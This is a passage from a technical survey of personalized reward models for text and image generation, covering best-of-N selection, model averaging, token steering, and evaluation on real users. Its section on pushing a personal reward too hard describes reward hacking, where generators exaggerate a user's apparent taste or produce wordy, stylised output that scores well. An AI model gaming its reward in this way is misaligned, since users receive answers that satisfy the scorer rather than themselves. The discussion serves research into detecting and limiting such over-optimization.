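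Computing time depends mostly on whether the reward model has to generate text. Reading a 50-word summary is fast, though slower than multiplying 32 weights. Writing an assessment for every response takes much longer, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of P-GenRM. Scoring the Chatbot Arena test set took 14 minutes on eight GPUs, or 23 minutes with 16 assessments for the user and eight from similar users. Long summaries can also distract the model. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a general summary for each task. The rewrites kept 22.8% of the text on average, and scores rose by 3.82 points across 13 tasks and three language models.

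A language model can write a convincing description of someone from almost no evidence, which is the main danger of representing preferences as text. In the Pets test, where users differed only in whether they liked dogs or cats, the untrained summarizer described one user as preferring short, factual information and rejecting detailed anecdotes. Training the summarizer to predict users' choices discourages it from including traits that don't help prediction, but a false trait that happens to predict choices earns the same reward as a true one.

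Ryan and colleagues compared their personas with what PRISM participants had written about the chatbot they wanted. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement came from the same person. For personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a strong match 56.1% of the time with the right participant and 46% to 47% of the time with a random one, so most of what made a persona fit its owner would also have fitted someone else. P-GenRM's rubrics have a related problem in that they are too precise, because three past choices cannot establish that a person cares exactly twice as much about helpfulness as about fluency.

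## From a personal reward to a personal answer

A personalized reward model can score answers for a particular user, but it can't write them. Training a generator on each user's rewards would take a training run and a stored model per person, and Bose and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible sets of user weights. Other methods need less training and storage because they share most of the work between users. They choose among finished answers, average a few trained models, steer a frozen model as it writes, or train one model that takes the user's weights as input.

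### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. Suppose the generator has written five answers to a question, and the reward model has two features, detail and humor. User C likes detail and mildly dislikes humor, so C's weights are (1, −0.5). User D's weights are (−0.5, 1). The last column uses the average of their weights, (0.25, 0.25).

| | Detail | Humor | Reward for C | Reward for D | Reward with averaged weights |
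|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Answer 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 |

C gets answer 1 and D gets answer 3. The averaged weights would give both of them answer 5, which is nobody's favorite.

The method requires training only the reward model and works with any generator, but each reply requires N generations and N scorings. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that scoring the candidates with an 8B reward model took about as much computation as generating them. They replaced it with a network of about 3 million parameters that takes as input the vectors the generator has already computed for the question, the user's history and the answer. They trained it to predict ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, between each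 candidate and the text the user wrote.

On nine datasets, this network chose better from 64 candidates than four general-purpose reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best of the four achieved at most 23% of the improvement possible from always choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score. That maximum is inflated, because some of the 64 candidates will share many words with the user's text by chance. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also scored highest on BLEU, another overlap measure, in only 12% to 37% of cases. The network may also have done better partly because it learned how people in general write headlines or reviews.

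Lee and colleagues found that their method's advantage carried over to best-of-N, even for PRISM participants with only three to five comparisons. The advantage of Barreto and colleagues' method also carried over to best-of-N in tests with simulated users.

### A preference matrix for picking drafts

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefReward*, use best-of-10 with a reward that needs no training.

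1. The system retrieves ten of the user's past texts.
2. At each point in a text, a language model estimates how likely each of 41 style words, such as "formal", "concise" or "humor", is to come next. The system rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and averages them over the text. The ten texts give a preference matrix with 10 rows and 41 columns.
3. The system averages the rows into one style profile, p̄.
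4. It generates ten drafts, computes a profile p for each in the same way, and returns the draft with the highest reward, −KL(p ‖ p̄).

Suppose there are only two style words, and the user's profile is 70% "concise" and 30% "vivid". A draft with a 60/40 profile gets a reward of −0.02, and one with a 90/10 profile gets −0.12. A weighted sum with a positive weight on concision would score the second draft higher, but this reward favors the user's usual mixture over a draft that exaggerates it.

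The table gives ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, between generated product reviews and the users' own reviews.

| | No personalization | Past texts in the prompt | PrefReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.314 | 0.302 | 0.316 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on the task | 0.260 | 0.328 | 0.339 |

The gain with Llama is negligible. With Gemma, the gain over past texts is larger, but the comparison doesn't include another way of choosing from the same ten drafts, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the user's own profile. The profile is also a rough measure, because the chance that "humor" is the next word in a review differs from the chance that the review is funny.

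### Averaging trained models

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained six versions of a 7B language model with reinforcement learning, each for one preference. The preferences formed three opposing pairs, such as concise or thorough answers. For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the method averages the parameters of the three matching models:

θ_user = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, where the weights add up to 1

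Averaging the models' parameters produces one model of the usual size, so generating an answer takes no extra compute. With ten pairs of opposing preferences, developers would train 20 models instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. Averaging the parameters isn't guaranteed to produce the averaged reward, but it can work when all the models start from the same one and stay close to it.

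The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences stated in its prompt. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the averaged models to the single model 53% of the time, but human judges preferred the single model 56% of the time. The averaged models were easier to extend. To add sassy and sarcastic styles, Jang and colleagues trained two new models, but they had to retrain the single model on all 16 combinations.

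In Jang and colleagues' method, users state their preferences, but weights learned from comparisons could be used instead. LoRe's weights fit the averaging formula directly, but those in Barreto and colleagues' model do not because they can be negative. That model could require training 32 generators, each on a single learned feature that may not be meaningful by itself. A service would also have to build a separate merged model for every mix of weights in use. Much of the later work avoids this by combining preferences in the next-word probabilities instead of the parameters.

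### Steering word by word

RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β KL(π ‖ π₀), for moving the generator π away from the base model π₀. For user u, the best possible generator under this penalty is

π_u(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r_u(x, y) / β)

Taking logarithms and applying the same rule to each token gives the general formula for steering:

log p_u(token) = log p₀(token) + r_u(token) / β + constant

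The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model would open a reply with "Hello" 60% of the time and "Hey" 40% of the time, and the user's reward for "Hey" is 1 higher than for "Hello". The chance of "Hey" rises to 64% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.25.

An ordinary reward model scores whole answers, so steering needs another source of rewards for single tokens. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets them from prompts. A small language model predicts the next token once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to be, for example, an emotional assistant. The difference in log-probability is the token's reward for "emotional". To find the user's weight for this attribute, Drift adds up these differences over each answer and subtracts the totals for rejected answers from the totals for chosen answers. It then scales the vector of attribute weights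 to length 1.

Drift starts with 41 attributes and steers with the seven that have the largest weights, positive or negative. Each new token then takes one pass through the large model and eight through the small one. No model needs training, but the method uses 50 to 100 comparisons per user, far more than most people would give. The tests on real choices covered only six PRISM participants.

Other methods get the token rewards by comparing two versions of the model. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) compares the base model's probabilities with those of a version fine-tuned for the user, so it needs a trained adapter for each person. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. It switches off the attention heads (small units inside the network) that carry the user's preferences, and amplifies the difference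 this makes to the predictions.

*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups similar users, trains LoRA matrices for each group, and stores a vector of 128 numbers for each user. The vector adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens. On news headlines, ROUGE-1 was 0.146 without personalization, 0.218 with the full method, and 0.148 without the user vectors. But in the training pairs, the chosen text was always the user's own and the rejected text always came from the group's model, so the adjustment may have learned to favor human writing in general as well as the user's own style.

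Ma and colleagues' small network can also steer generation. When the generator's next-token prediction is uncertain, the system shifts the probabilities in the direction that would raise the network's score. Using the compute of one generation, this did about as well as best-of-2 to best-of-4 on short texts and long answers, but no better than best-of-2 on explanations of recommendations. Part of the gain may not come from steering, because the steered model always took the most probable token, while the best-of-N candidates were sampled randomly.

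### One model for every mix of weights

Jang and colleagues' single model received the user's preferences as words. Later systems accept numerical weights, but they often apply them through reward models that guide a frozen generator token by token. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a separate token-level reward model for each objective. *PARM* (2025) uses one reward model for all objectives, with the weights as input. *UniARM* (2026) turns each objective's written description into a vector and gives the reward model the weighted mix of these vectors. In all three, a user would have to supply the weights, but a reward-feature model could estimate them from comparisons.

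The table compares the basic form of each approach, leaving out soft prompts, which can do without a reward model.

| | Trained in advance | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | One reward model | N generations and N scorings |
| Averaged models | One generator per preference | One generation, from a model merged for the user |
| Word-by-word steering | A source of token rewards, unless prompts supply them | One generation, with extra computation for each token |
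| One generator that takes the weights | One generator, on many mixes of weights | One generation |

Best-of-N is the simplest method to add to a service that already has a personalized reward model. It is also the hardest to over-optimize, because it can only choose among answers the generator already produces.

### Pushing a personal reward too hard

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when a generator's reward keeps rising while the user's real satisfaction levels off or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among the symptoms. It warns that the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule them out.

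Cai and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for personal rewards, which are learned from little feedback, which is often narrow. Choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards, and both are independent and normally distributed, the chosen answer's advantage over the average candidate is, on average, only half what its score suggests. Extra candidates still help despite errors of this kind, but less than they would if the scores were accurate.

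Optimizing harder for the reward does harm when the reward is wrong specifically about extreme answers. If humor has a positive weight, more humor always raises the score, and ten choices between ordinary answers don't show how much is too much. The model can then exaggerate the user's taste, as Li and colleagues' model did when it wrote empty summaries for people who preferred short ones.

Song and colleagues varied the strength of their user vectors and found that moderate strength worked best. Beyond that, the vector overwhelmed the content and quality dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues report a similar case with context steering, a method that amplifies the difference a user's history makes to each prediction. With the fine-tuned Gemma model, ROUGE-1 was 0.260 without personalization, 0.287 at strength 1 and 0.249 at strength 2. With Llama 2, both strengths did worse than no personalization.

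How hard a developer can safely push depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure the push by the KL divergence K from the base model. For best-of-N, the usual formula is

K = ln N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 0.8 for five candidates and 3.2 for 64. In their simplified model, the real gain from M comparisons is at most

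s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, pushing harder can't raise this limit and risks over-optimization. The safe distance from the base model therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiments testing this used a 70B reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The highest gain for each amount of data closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well. These results can't provide a safe N for a user with ten comparisons, because the experiments used at least 600 pooled choices and a personal reward also relies on features learned from other people. The results do support steering more gently when there is less data.

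The usual remedy is to limit the distance from the base model, with a larger β or a smaller N. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that without such a limit, a decoder can produce unnatural text that scores well. But the limit doesn't correct wrong weights. Drift's scaling adds to the risk, because a user whose choices nearly cancel out gets a weight vector as long as that of a user with consistent choices. Cai and colleagues suggest training penalties that keep personal rewards within acceptable bounds, or a shared safety model that filters the output.

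Another remedy pulls the weights towards those of the average user. A simple version is

w = (n w_fitted + k w_average) / (n + k)

where n is the user's number of comparisons and k sets the strength of the pull. Lee and colleagues' prior and Cai and colleagues' learned starting weights work in a similar spirit, while PReF's penalty pulls towards zero, where all answers score the same. In the five-answer example, if n and k are both 10, C's weights become (0.625, −0.125) and D's become (−0.125, 0.625). D still gets answer 3, but C now gets answer 5 instead of answer 1. If C's fitted weights were right, this costs C half a point of reward. If they reflected a few unrepresentative choices, answer 5 may well be the better pick.

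## Personal taste in image generation

A personal reward can also steer image generation, but image generators work differently from language models. Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image. In training, the system blends a real image z₀ with random noise z₁ to get z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁. The network receives the blend, the noise level t and a caption, and learns to predict the difference z₁ − z₀. If one number in the image is 0.8 and the corresponding noise value is −0.4, the blend at t = 0.5 is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small fraction of the difference it predicts, using the user's prompt as the caption. The same prompt can produce many different images because each starting noise leads to a different one.

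An image prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk" has no correct picture. It leaves the colors, light and viewpoint to the generator, and two people who type the same words may want very different results, as Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. By contrast, nearly everyone who asks a chatbot a factual question wants the correct answer, and people differ mainly over length and tone. How much disagreement appears in preference data also depends on the instructions given to raters, and Pick-a-Pic's rubric may have hidden some of it.

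### Taste and subject

"Personalized image generation" often means teaching a model to draw one particular face, pet or object. *DreamBoothDPO* (2025) describes the usual recipe. The developer collects a few photos of the subject and chooses a new token, V*, to stand for it. Fine-tuning then minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c′, t)‖²

where ε is the noise in a blended photo, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and c′ is the caption "a photo of a V*". Afterwards, a prompt for "V* on a beach" should show the same dog on a beach.

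When a model learns to reproduce a particular subject from photos, anyone can check the result against the photos. Taste is harder to check, because it has to carry over to subjects the user has never asked for, and only the user can judge the result. It is also harder to learn from examples. A user who likes five watercolors of cats may like cats, watercolors, or both.

### Predicting one person's ratings

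PAMELA (styled PAM∃LA) is a dataset and a personalized reward model from April 2026. Maerten and colleagues generated 5,077 images with two recent models, FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. About 2,000 resemble artworks, and the rest resemble photographs of subjects such as fashion, food and architecture. About 200 people rated the images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", according to how beautiful they found each one and how much they liked it. The dataset has about 70,000 ratings, an average of 365 per person and about 15 per image. Researchers can therefore see where people disagree about the same image, which PRISM seldom allows for text.

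The predictor uses frozen networks to turn the image, its prompt, a description of its content and style, and the user's demographic details into vectors. A small transformer combines these vectors with a learned embedding of the user to predict that user's rating. It trains directly on ratings, without the Bradley-Terry formula. The training data also included two older collections of individual ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

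An unseen user has no embedding, so the system first computes a profile from 15 images that the person has rated:

p_u = Σ r_i v_i / Σ r_i

Here r_i is the rating of image i and v_i is the image's vector. The system finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches. CoPL places new users similarly, but this system doesn't need users to have judged the same images. The profile is a crude summary because the formula makes sense only for positive ratings, so even a disliked image moves the profile towards its vector, and because the result depends partly on which images the person saw.

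The table shows how often each model predicted which of two images had the higher rating, for 27 unseen users. The first column uses each person's own ratings and the second uses the average rating. ImageReward, Q-Align and HPSv3 are uniform models.

| | Individual ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| Q-Align, aesthetics version | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
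| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

PAMELA's two-point lead over HPSv3 on individual ratings is weak evidence for personalization. PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same study, while the uniform models were trained only on other data. PAMELA's headline figure is also its best result on the test users across several settings for the number of rated images and similar users. With 5 or 10 rated images instead of 15, its accuracy was 63.7% to 64.7%, about the same as HPSv3's.

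In an appendix experiment, Maerten and colleagues removed the user embedding and kept the demographic details. Averaged over the three collections, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.2% on users seen in training but rose from 70.6% to 71.9% on unseen users. The embedding therefore captured something about people with hundreds of ratings, but the embeddings borrowed for unseen users reduced accuracy. They kept the full model because its accuracy dropped least between seen and unseen users, which is a different goal from the highest accuracy on either group.

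They also tested pairs on which users had opposite preferences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. PAMELA reached 61.4% for seen users and 55.2% for unseen ones. Many of its errors on ordinary pairs involved images that the user had rated almost equally. As they dropped more of these near-ties, PAMELA's accuracy approached 80%, but HPSv3 improved too, and PAMELA's lead grew only slightly.

### Searching for a better prompt

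Maerten and colleagues use the reward model's predictions to revise the prompt, without changing the image generator. A small language model writes 20 variations of the prompt, FLUX.2 generates an image from each, and the reward model scores the images. The best prompt is then varied in the next round, for up to five rounds. This can take 100 images for one request, but it works with any generator that accepts text.

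In a blind test, people compared pairs of images for 18 prompts. The images came from the original prompts, from prompts optimized with uniform models, or from prompts optimized for one of six users in the training data. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 7,650 comparisons and converted the results to the Elo scale.

| Image | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Optimized with PAMELA for the viewer | 1065 |
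| Optimized with PAMELA for someone else | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized with Q-Align | 922 |

These scores imply that viewers would choose an image optimized for them over the original 57% of the time, and over one optimized for someone else 54% of the time. Slightly more than half of the 49-point gain is therefore specific to the viewer. Shenfeld and colleagues' test of PReF with volunteers did not include this comparison. The personal effect here is small and was measured in only six people, all of whom had already rated many images.

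The low scores of the uniform models are a clear case of over-optimization. Their images drifted towards an oversaturated look that people liked less than the originals, even though HPSv3 had predicted individual ratings nearly as well as PAMELA did.

### Writing out a user's criteria

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) proposes PIGReward, which needs no training for each user. Like the reasoning reward models for text, it writes an assessment before outputting a judgment. It consists of two fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input.

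1. The first copy looks at each of the user's past choices and writes a reason why the user might have preferred one image to the other.
2. The second copy reads these reasons and a new pair of images, and proposes criteria for this user, such as realism or imaginative detail.
3. It scores both images on each criterion, adds up the scores and picks the image with the higher total.

To train the first copy, the researchers had it explain each choice in a general dataset twice, once given the correct choice and once given the reverse. They then used DPO to make explanations of the correct choice more likely. They trained the second copy on about 4,000 assessments by GPT-4o, after removing those that reached the wrong answer. Neither step shows whether a reason is the user's own, because a plausible explanation that fits the choice passes both.

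The PIGBench test set was built from 100 vague prompts. GPT-4o expanded each prompt into four versions, an image generator drew them, and people ranked the four images by preference. The researchers dropped sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. The benchmark has 75 user records, each covering 5 to 15 sets. The table also includes two other collections, PIP and PASTA. UnifiedReward is a uniform reward model that takes images and text as input.

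| | Past choices given | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | no | 51.0% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| UnifiedReward | no | 48.5% | 37.5% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | yes | 61.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | yes | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

PIGReward's 17-point lead on PIGBench is large. Most PIGBench scores are multiples of 1/106, so the test probably had about 106 comparisons, which would give PIGReward's score a margin of error of around seven points. Both training steps improved accuracy, which was 56.9% without either, 58.5% with only the second copy trained, and 70.8% with only the first.

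The results on Pick-a-Pic are less convincing. PickScore was trained on that dataset and reached 68% in Chen and colleagues' tests of PAL, yet here it scored no better than chance. PIGReward's 63.8% is below that 68%, although the test pairs differ. Another problem is that PIP records only images that users liked, so the rejected image in each pair does not reflect a real choice.

PIGReward can also train a language model to improve prompts. The language model writes two expanded versions of a prompt, the generator draws both, and PIGReward picks the image that should suit the user better. DPO then trains the language model to make the prompt behind that image more likely for that user. The extra image generation happens during training, so the service doesn't have to draw many images for every request, as it would with PAMELA's search. The people who had created PIGBench's records preferred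 the results to images from the original prompts and from a general prompt improver.

### Early ways of steering the generator

In *ViPer* (2024), an early approach, Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues had users describe their taste by commenting once on a set of images. A language model turned the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual attributes. One user's likes included "eerie", "surrealism" and "monochromatic", and their dislikes included "cheerful colors", "anime" and "minimalism".

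ViPer applies the lists through classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow a condition more strongly. At each step, the model makes a prediction v₀ without the condition and a prediction v_c with it, and then uses

v = v₀ + g(v_c − v₀)

A strength g above 1 exaggerates the condition's effect. This can steer generation towards attributes the user likes and away from those they dislike.

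Users can read and correct such lists, but they have to describe what they like, and many people find that hard with pictures. Dang, Singh and colleagues removed this step in 2025 with personalized preference fine-tuning of diffusion models. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, takes in a few of the user's past choices, and its internal vectors become an extra input to the generator. The researchers then train the generator on many users' choices with a form of DPO. A new user has to make only a few choices, but developers have to fine-tune each new generator.

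### Fitting weights and improving the noise

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents PAT, a reward-feature model for images that leaves the generator unchanged. The reward r_u(c, x) of image x for prompt c combines 50 shared features with the user's personal weights, λ_u.

The features start from ViPer's list of about 512 attributes, which covers properties such as art style, color palette and mood. A vision-language model marked each attribute as present or absent in 50,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, reduced the 512 marks to 50 numbers. A scoring network then learned to produce 50 scores from an image and its prompt. One part of its loss trains every score to be higher for the images that people chose, and another keeps each score tied to its own visual attributes.

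PAT fits the weights to past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and splits them into a shared part and a personal part:

λ_u = G + b_u

G is the same for everyone, and a penalty on the size of b_u keeps users who have made few choices close to G. In the full method, training alternates between fitting the weights and improving the scoring network.

Bai and colleagues tested this on the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who made the most choices. They set aside 50 pairs from each user for testing and trained on the rest.

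| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Personal weights, improved features | 77.1% |
| Personal weights, original features | 74.7% |
| Same weights for all, improved features | 69.5% |
| Same weights for all, original features | 65.9% |

Personal weights added between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training pairs. On real choices between texts, Cai and colleagues found a gain of only about one point over a uniform model. Part of the difference may come from the test. On Pick-a-Pic's website, the chosen image stays on screen and is compared with a new one, so the same image can appear in several of a user's pairs. A random split can put some of those pairs in the training data and others in the test data. The result also covers only unusually active users.

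A smaller experiment shows that PAT can predict choices well even when its weights are wrong. The researchers invented a user with weights of (0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25, 0.22) on five existing image scores. From 100 choices, PAT recovered (0.17, 0.00, 0.12, 0.27, 0.44), which drops the second score and doubles the weight on the fifth. Those weights still predicted 88.7% of new choices, because the scores overlap and one can partly substitute for another.

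To generate an image, PAT looks for a better starting noise. If M(c, z) is the picture that the frozen generator draws from prompt c and noise z, each update is

z ← z + ℓ ∇_z r_u(c, M(c, z))

The gradient ∇_z gives the direction in which to change the noise to increase the finished picture's reward, and ℓ is the step size. Bai and colleagues made 30 updates with Stable Diffusion 3.5, and each update runs the generator's 30 denoising steps. One picture therefore takes 900 denoising steps, plus backpropagating through them. The method also needs access to the generator's internals, so it cannot use a model available only through an API.

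GPT-5.5 judged the results by writing a profile of each user from ten recorded choices and picking the image that better fit the profile. It preferred PAT's images to the unpersonalized ones 63.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the researchers' own version of Dang and colleagues' method and 55.7% for a text profile added to the prompt. PAT's images showed no general improvement on four uniform scores, which makes it less likely that the judge simply favored better pictures. But no users saw the images. The test also did not include images made with another person's weights, so some of the 63% could come from G, the taste that everyone shares.

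### Shifting each word of the prompt

Premier, from March 2026, changes how the generator processes the prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Premier*, build on FLUX.1, a diffusion model that uses a modulation vector y to adjust the text and image tokens inside the network. Normally every token gets the same y. Premier gives each text token its own version:

y_i^j = y + Δ_shared(e_u, e_i) + Δ_distinct^j(e_u, e_i)

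Here e_u is the user's embedding, e_i is the vector for text token i, and j is the layer of the generator. Two small networks, called adapters, compute the shifts. One is the same in every layer, and the other varies by layer. Because the shifts depend on the token, a user's taste can affect "sky" differently from "street". Results were somewhat worse when an empty prompt replaced the real one, so that every word was treated the same.

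Wang, Wei and colleagues train the embeddings and adapters together on images that 1,000 users liked, while keeping the generator frozen. They first used the ordinary diffusion loss, which only measures how well the model removes noise from each image, and the pictures for different users came out much alike. They explain that the adapters fitted the text and learned what people like in general. The caption and the noisy image already contain most of what the model needs to restore the picture, so the user embedding can reduce the loss only a little. The loss also doesn't compare users with one another. The outcome resembles posterior collapse in variational preference learning, although Premier has no encoder.

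Their remedy is a dispersion loss, which pushes users apart:

L_disp = log Σ exp(−‖Δ(e_u) − Δ(e_v)‖)

The sum runs over the other users v in the batch, and the shifts Δ are computed with an empty prompt so that the text has no influence. With two other users, the loss is 0.69 if all the shifts are identical and −2.31 if both others are at a distance of 3. Random differences between users would lower the loss equally well, so the diffusion loss is still needed to make each shift fit the right user. On a subset of 20 users, the preference score was 0.70 when the dispersion loss for the common shift had a weight of 0.1, 0.67 with a weight of 1, and 0.56 with a weight of 0.01.

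For a new user, Premier keeps the adapters and the 1,000 existing embeddings fixed and learns how to mix the embeddings. This worked better than training a new embedding when the user had fewer than eight liked images, but worse with longer histories. Premier also needs many training users. With 100 instead of 1,000, the preference score on the same 20 users fell to 0.50.

The main test used 50 new users with eight images each. A model released with ViPer produces the preference score by estimating how much a user would like a new image, based on images they liked and disliked. The last column measures how well the image matches the prompt. InstantStyle copies the style of a single reference image.

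| | Preference score | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, not personalized | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| ViPer | 0.516 | 0.298 |
| InstantStyle | 0.628 | 0.299 |
| Premier without the dispersion loss | 0.450 | 0.316 |
| Premier | 0.689 | 0.318 |
| Separate LoRA for each user | 0.710 | 0.301 |

The dispersion loss accounts for most of the gain over plain FLUX.1. A separate LoRA for each user scored slightly higher than Premier on preference but followed prompts less well, in one case drawing two airplanes instead of three. Each LoRA takes 10.7 MB, compared with 61 KB for a Premier embedding. Premier also needs adapters that take 1.8 GB in total, so it saves storage once a service has more than about 170 users.

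The comparison is unfair to ViPer, which is designed to use people's comments on images but was given automatic captions of liked images, which don't describe what someone likes about a picture. InstantStyle's high score with only one liked image also suggests that the scoring model rewards resemblance to a user's past favorites. Forty human experts preferred Premier's images too, but they were not the users and judged from six of each user's liked images.

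Another test does not distinguish learning a taste from learning a subject. The researchers chose four "real-world" preferences, for three video games and the cartoon Chiikawa, and trained an embedding on eight images of each. They count it as a success that the generated characters closely resembled those in the images. A method that teaches the model to draw particular characters would also pass this test.

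### Midjourney's profiles

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, lets users build a personal profile by judging images. The first version required at least 200 ratings, counting both choices between two images and "likes" on the website, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature*. Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 in *Profiles and Moodboards*, which described a profile as fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improving at 2,000. Users now click on images while scrolling through a list, which Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* describes as faster, more accurate and less stressful than choosing between pairs.

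Users can have several profiles and apply one by adding "--p" to a prompt or by turning personalization on for all prompts. They can also build a moodboard, a collection of images whose style the generator imitates, and use it with a ranking profile. A "stylize" setting from 0 to 1,000 (default 100) controls how strongly a moodboard affects the picture, according to Midjourney's *Moodboards*. An older help page describes the same control for ranking profiles.

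The current model, version 8.2, became the default in July 2026. According to Midjourney's *Version 8.2*, it understands personal taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, and offers a larger pool of images for building new profiles. Midjourney states in its help center that a user's global profile from version 7 also works with 8.2. Version 8 had no global profile as of late October, according to the independent guide *AI Image Generation*, although users could create other version 8 profiles. The global version 7 profile also largely determines which images appear in the website's "For You" feed, according to Midjourney's *Website Overview*.

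Midjourney's announcements explain what users do, but not how the system uses their ratings to generate images. They also give no accuracy figures, so the feature can't be compared with PAMELA or PAT. The recommended numbers of ratings are still informative, because Midjourney has good reason to keep the setup short yet recommends far more ratings than the handful most research methods are designed for.

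### Quick judgments and mixed reasons

Midjourney estimates in *Personalization for Niji*, an announcement about its anime model, that rating 200 images takes about five minutes, or 1.5 seconds per image. Reading two chatbot answers can take a minute or more. The average PAMELA participant rated about eight times as many images as the average PRISM participant rated answers. A shortage of data limits personalization less for images than for text, at least among people willing to rate images.

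Each judgment is harder to interpret, however. If someone prefers a photo of a beach to an abstract painting, the reason could be the subject, the medium, the colors or the mood. Two images for the same prompt differ much less in subject, so the choice is better evidence of taste in style, but it can't show which subjects the person enjoys. PAMELA's prompts vary style and content separately for this reason. Midjourney asks users of its Style Creator, a tool for designing a style, to ignore the content of the sample images.

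A system that mixes up a user's preferences for subject and style can change the subject the user has chosen. Maerten and colleagues told the language model in their prompt search to leave the content unchanged. Given a prompt about plants on raw concrete walls, it still added a "mystical forest" for one user and a "city street" for another. Each addition appeared in two separate runs, so the reward model probably favored it. Midjourney presents such changes as a benefit, advertising that personalization of its anime model alters every element of an image to suit the user's taste.

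The mood a person wants also depends on the purpose of the picture. Someone who likes dark, eerie images may still want a cheerful birthday card, and a single set of weights would make the card gloomier. Premier's shifts for each word can vary with the prompt, and PIGReward can choose new criteria for each pair, but neither study tested whether one person's taste changes with the occasion. Midjourney lets users keep separate profiles for different projects and choose one for each prompt.

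## How well the methods do on real people

CoPL predicted 97% of the choices of simulated users whose preferences differed only over length, but 62% on UF-P with four types of user. The method was the same, so the difference comes from the tests. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what a uniform model scores on the same pairs and the highest score possible.

### Reading an accuracy figure

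On Choi and colleagues' version of UF-P with two types of user, the uniform model scored 61.8% and the oracle, which knows each user's type, 64.5%, so a personalized model that scores 62% may have learned nothing personal. The share of the available gain that a method achieves is more informative:

(accuracy − uniform) / (oracle − uniform)

CoPL's accuracy of 63.8% covers 2.0 points of the 2.7-point gap, or 74%. Because the gap is so narrow, an error of half a point in the accuracy would change that share by about 19 percentage points.

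A fair evaluation compares the personalized model with a uniform model built on the same network and trained on the same choices. Otherwise, the gain may come from the extra training. The evaluation should also report separate results for controversial pairs and for unseen users, along with the number of test choices. With 1,000 independent test choices, the margin of error is about three percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains in this field.

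Real people's true rewards are unknown, so nobody can build an oracle for them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people's consistency with themselves as the upper limit, and calls the gap between that limit and a uniform model's accuracy the room for personalization.

### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

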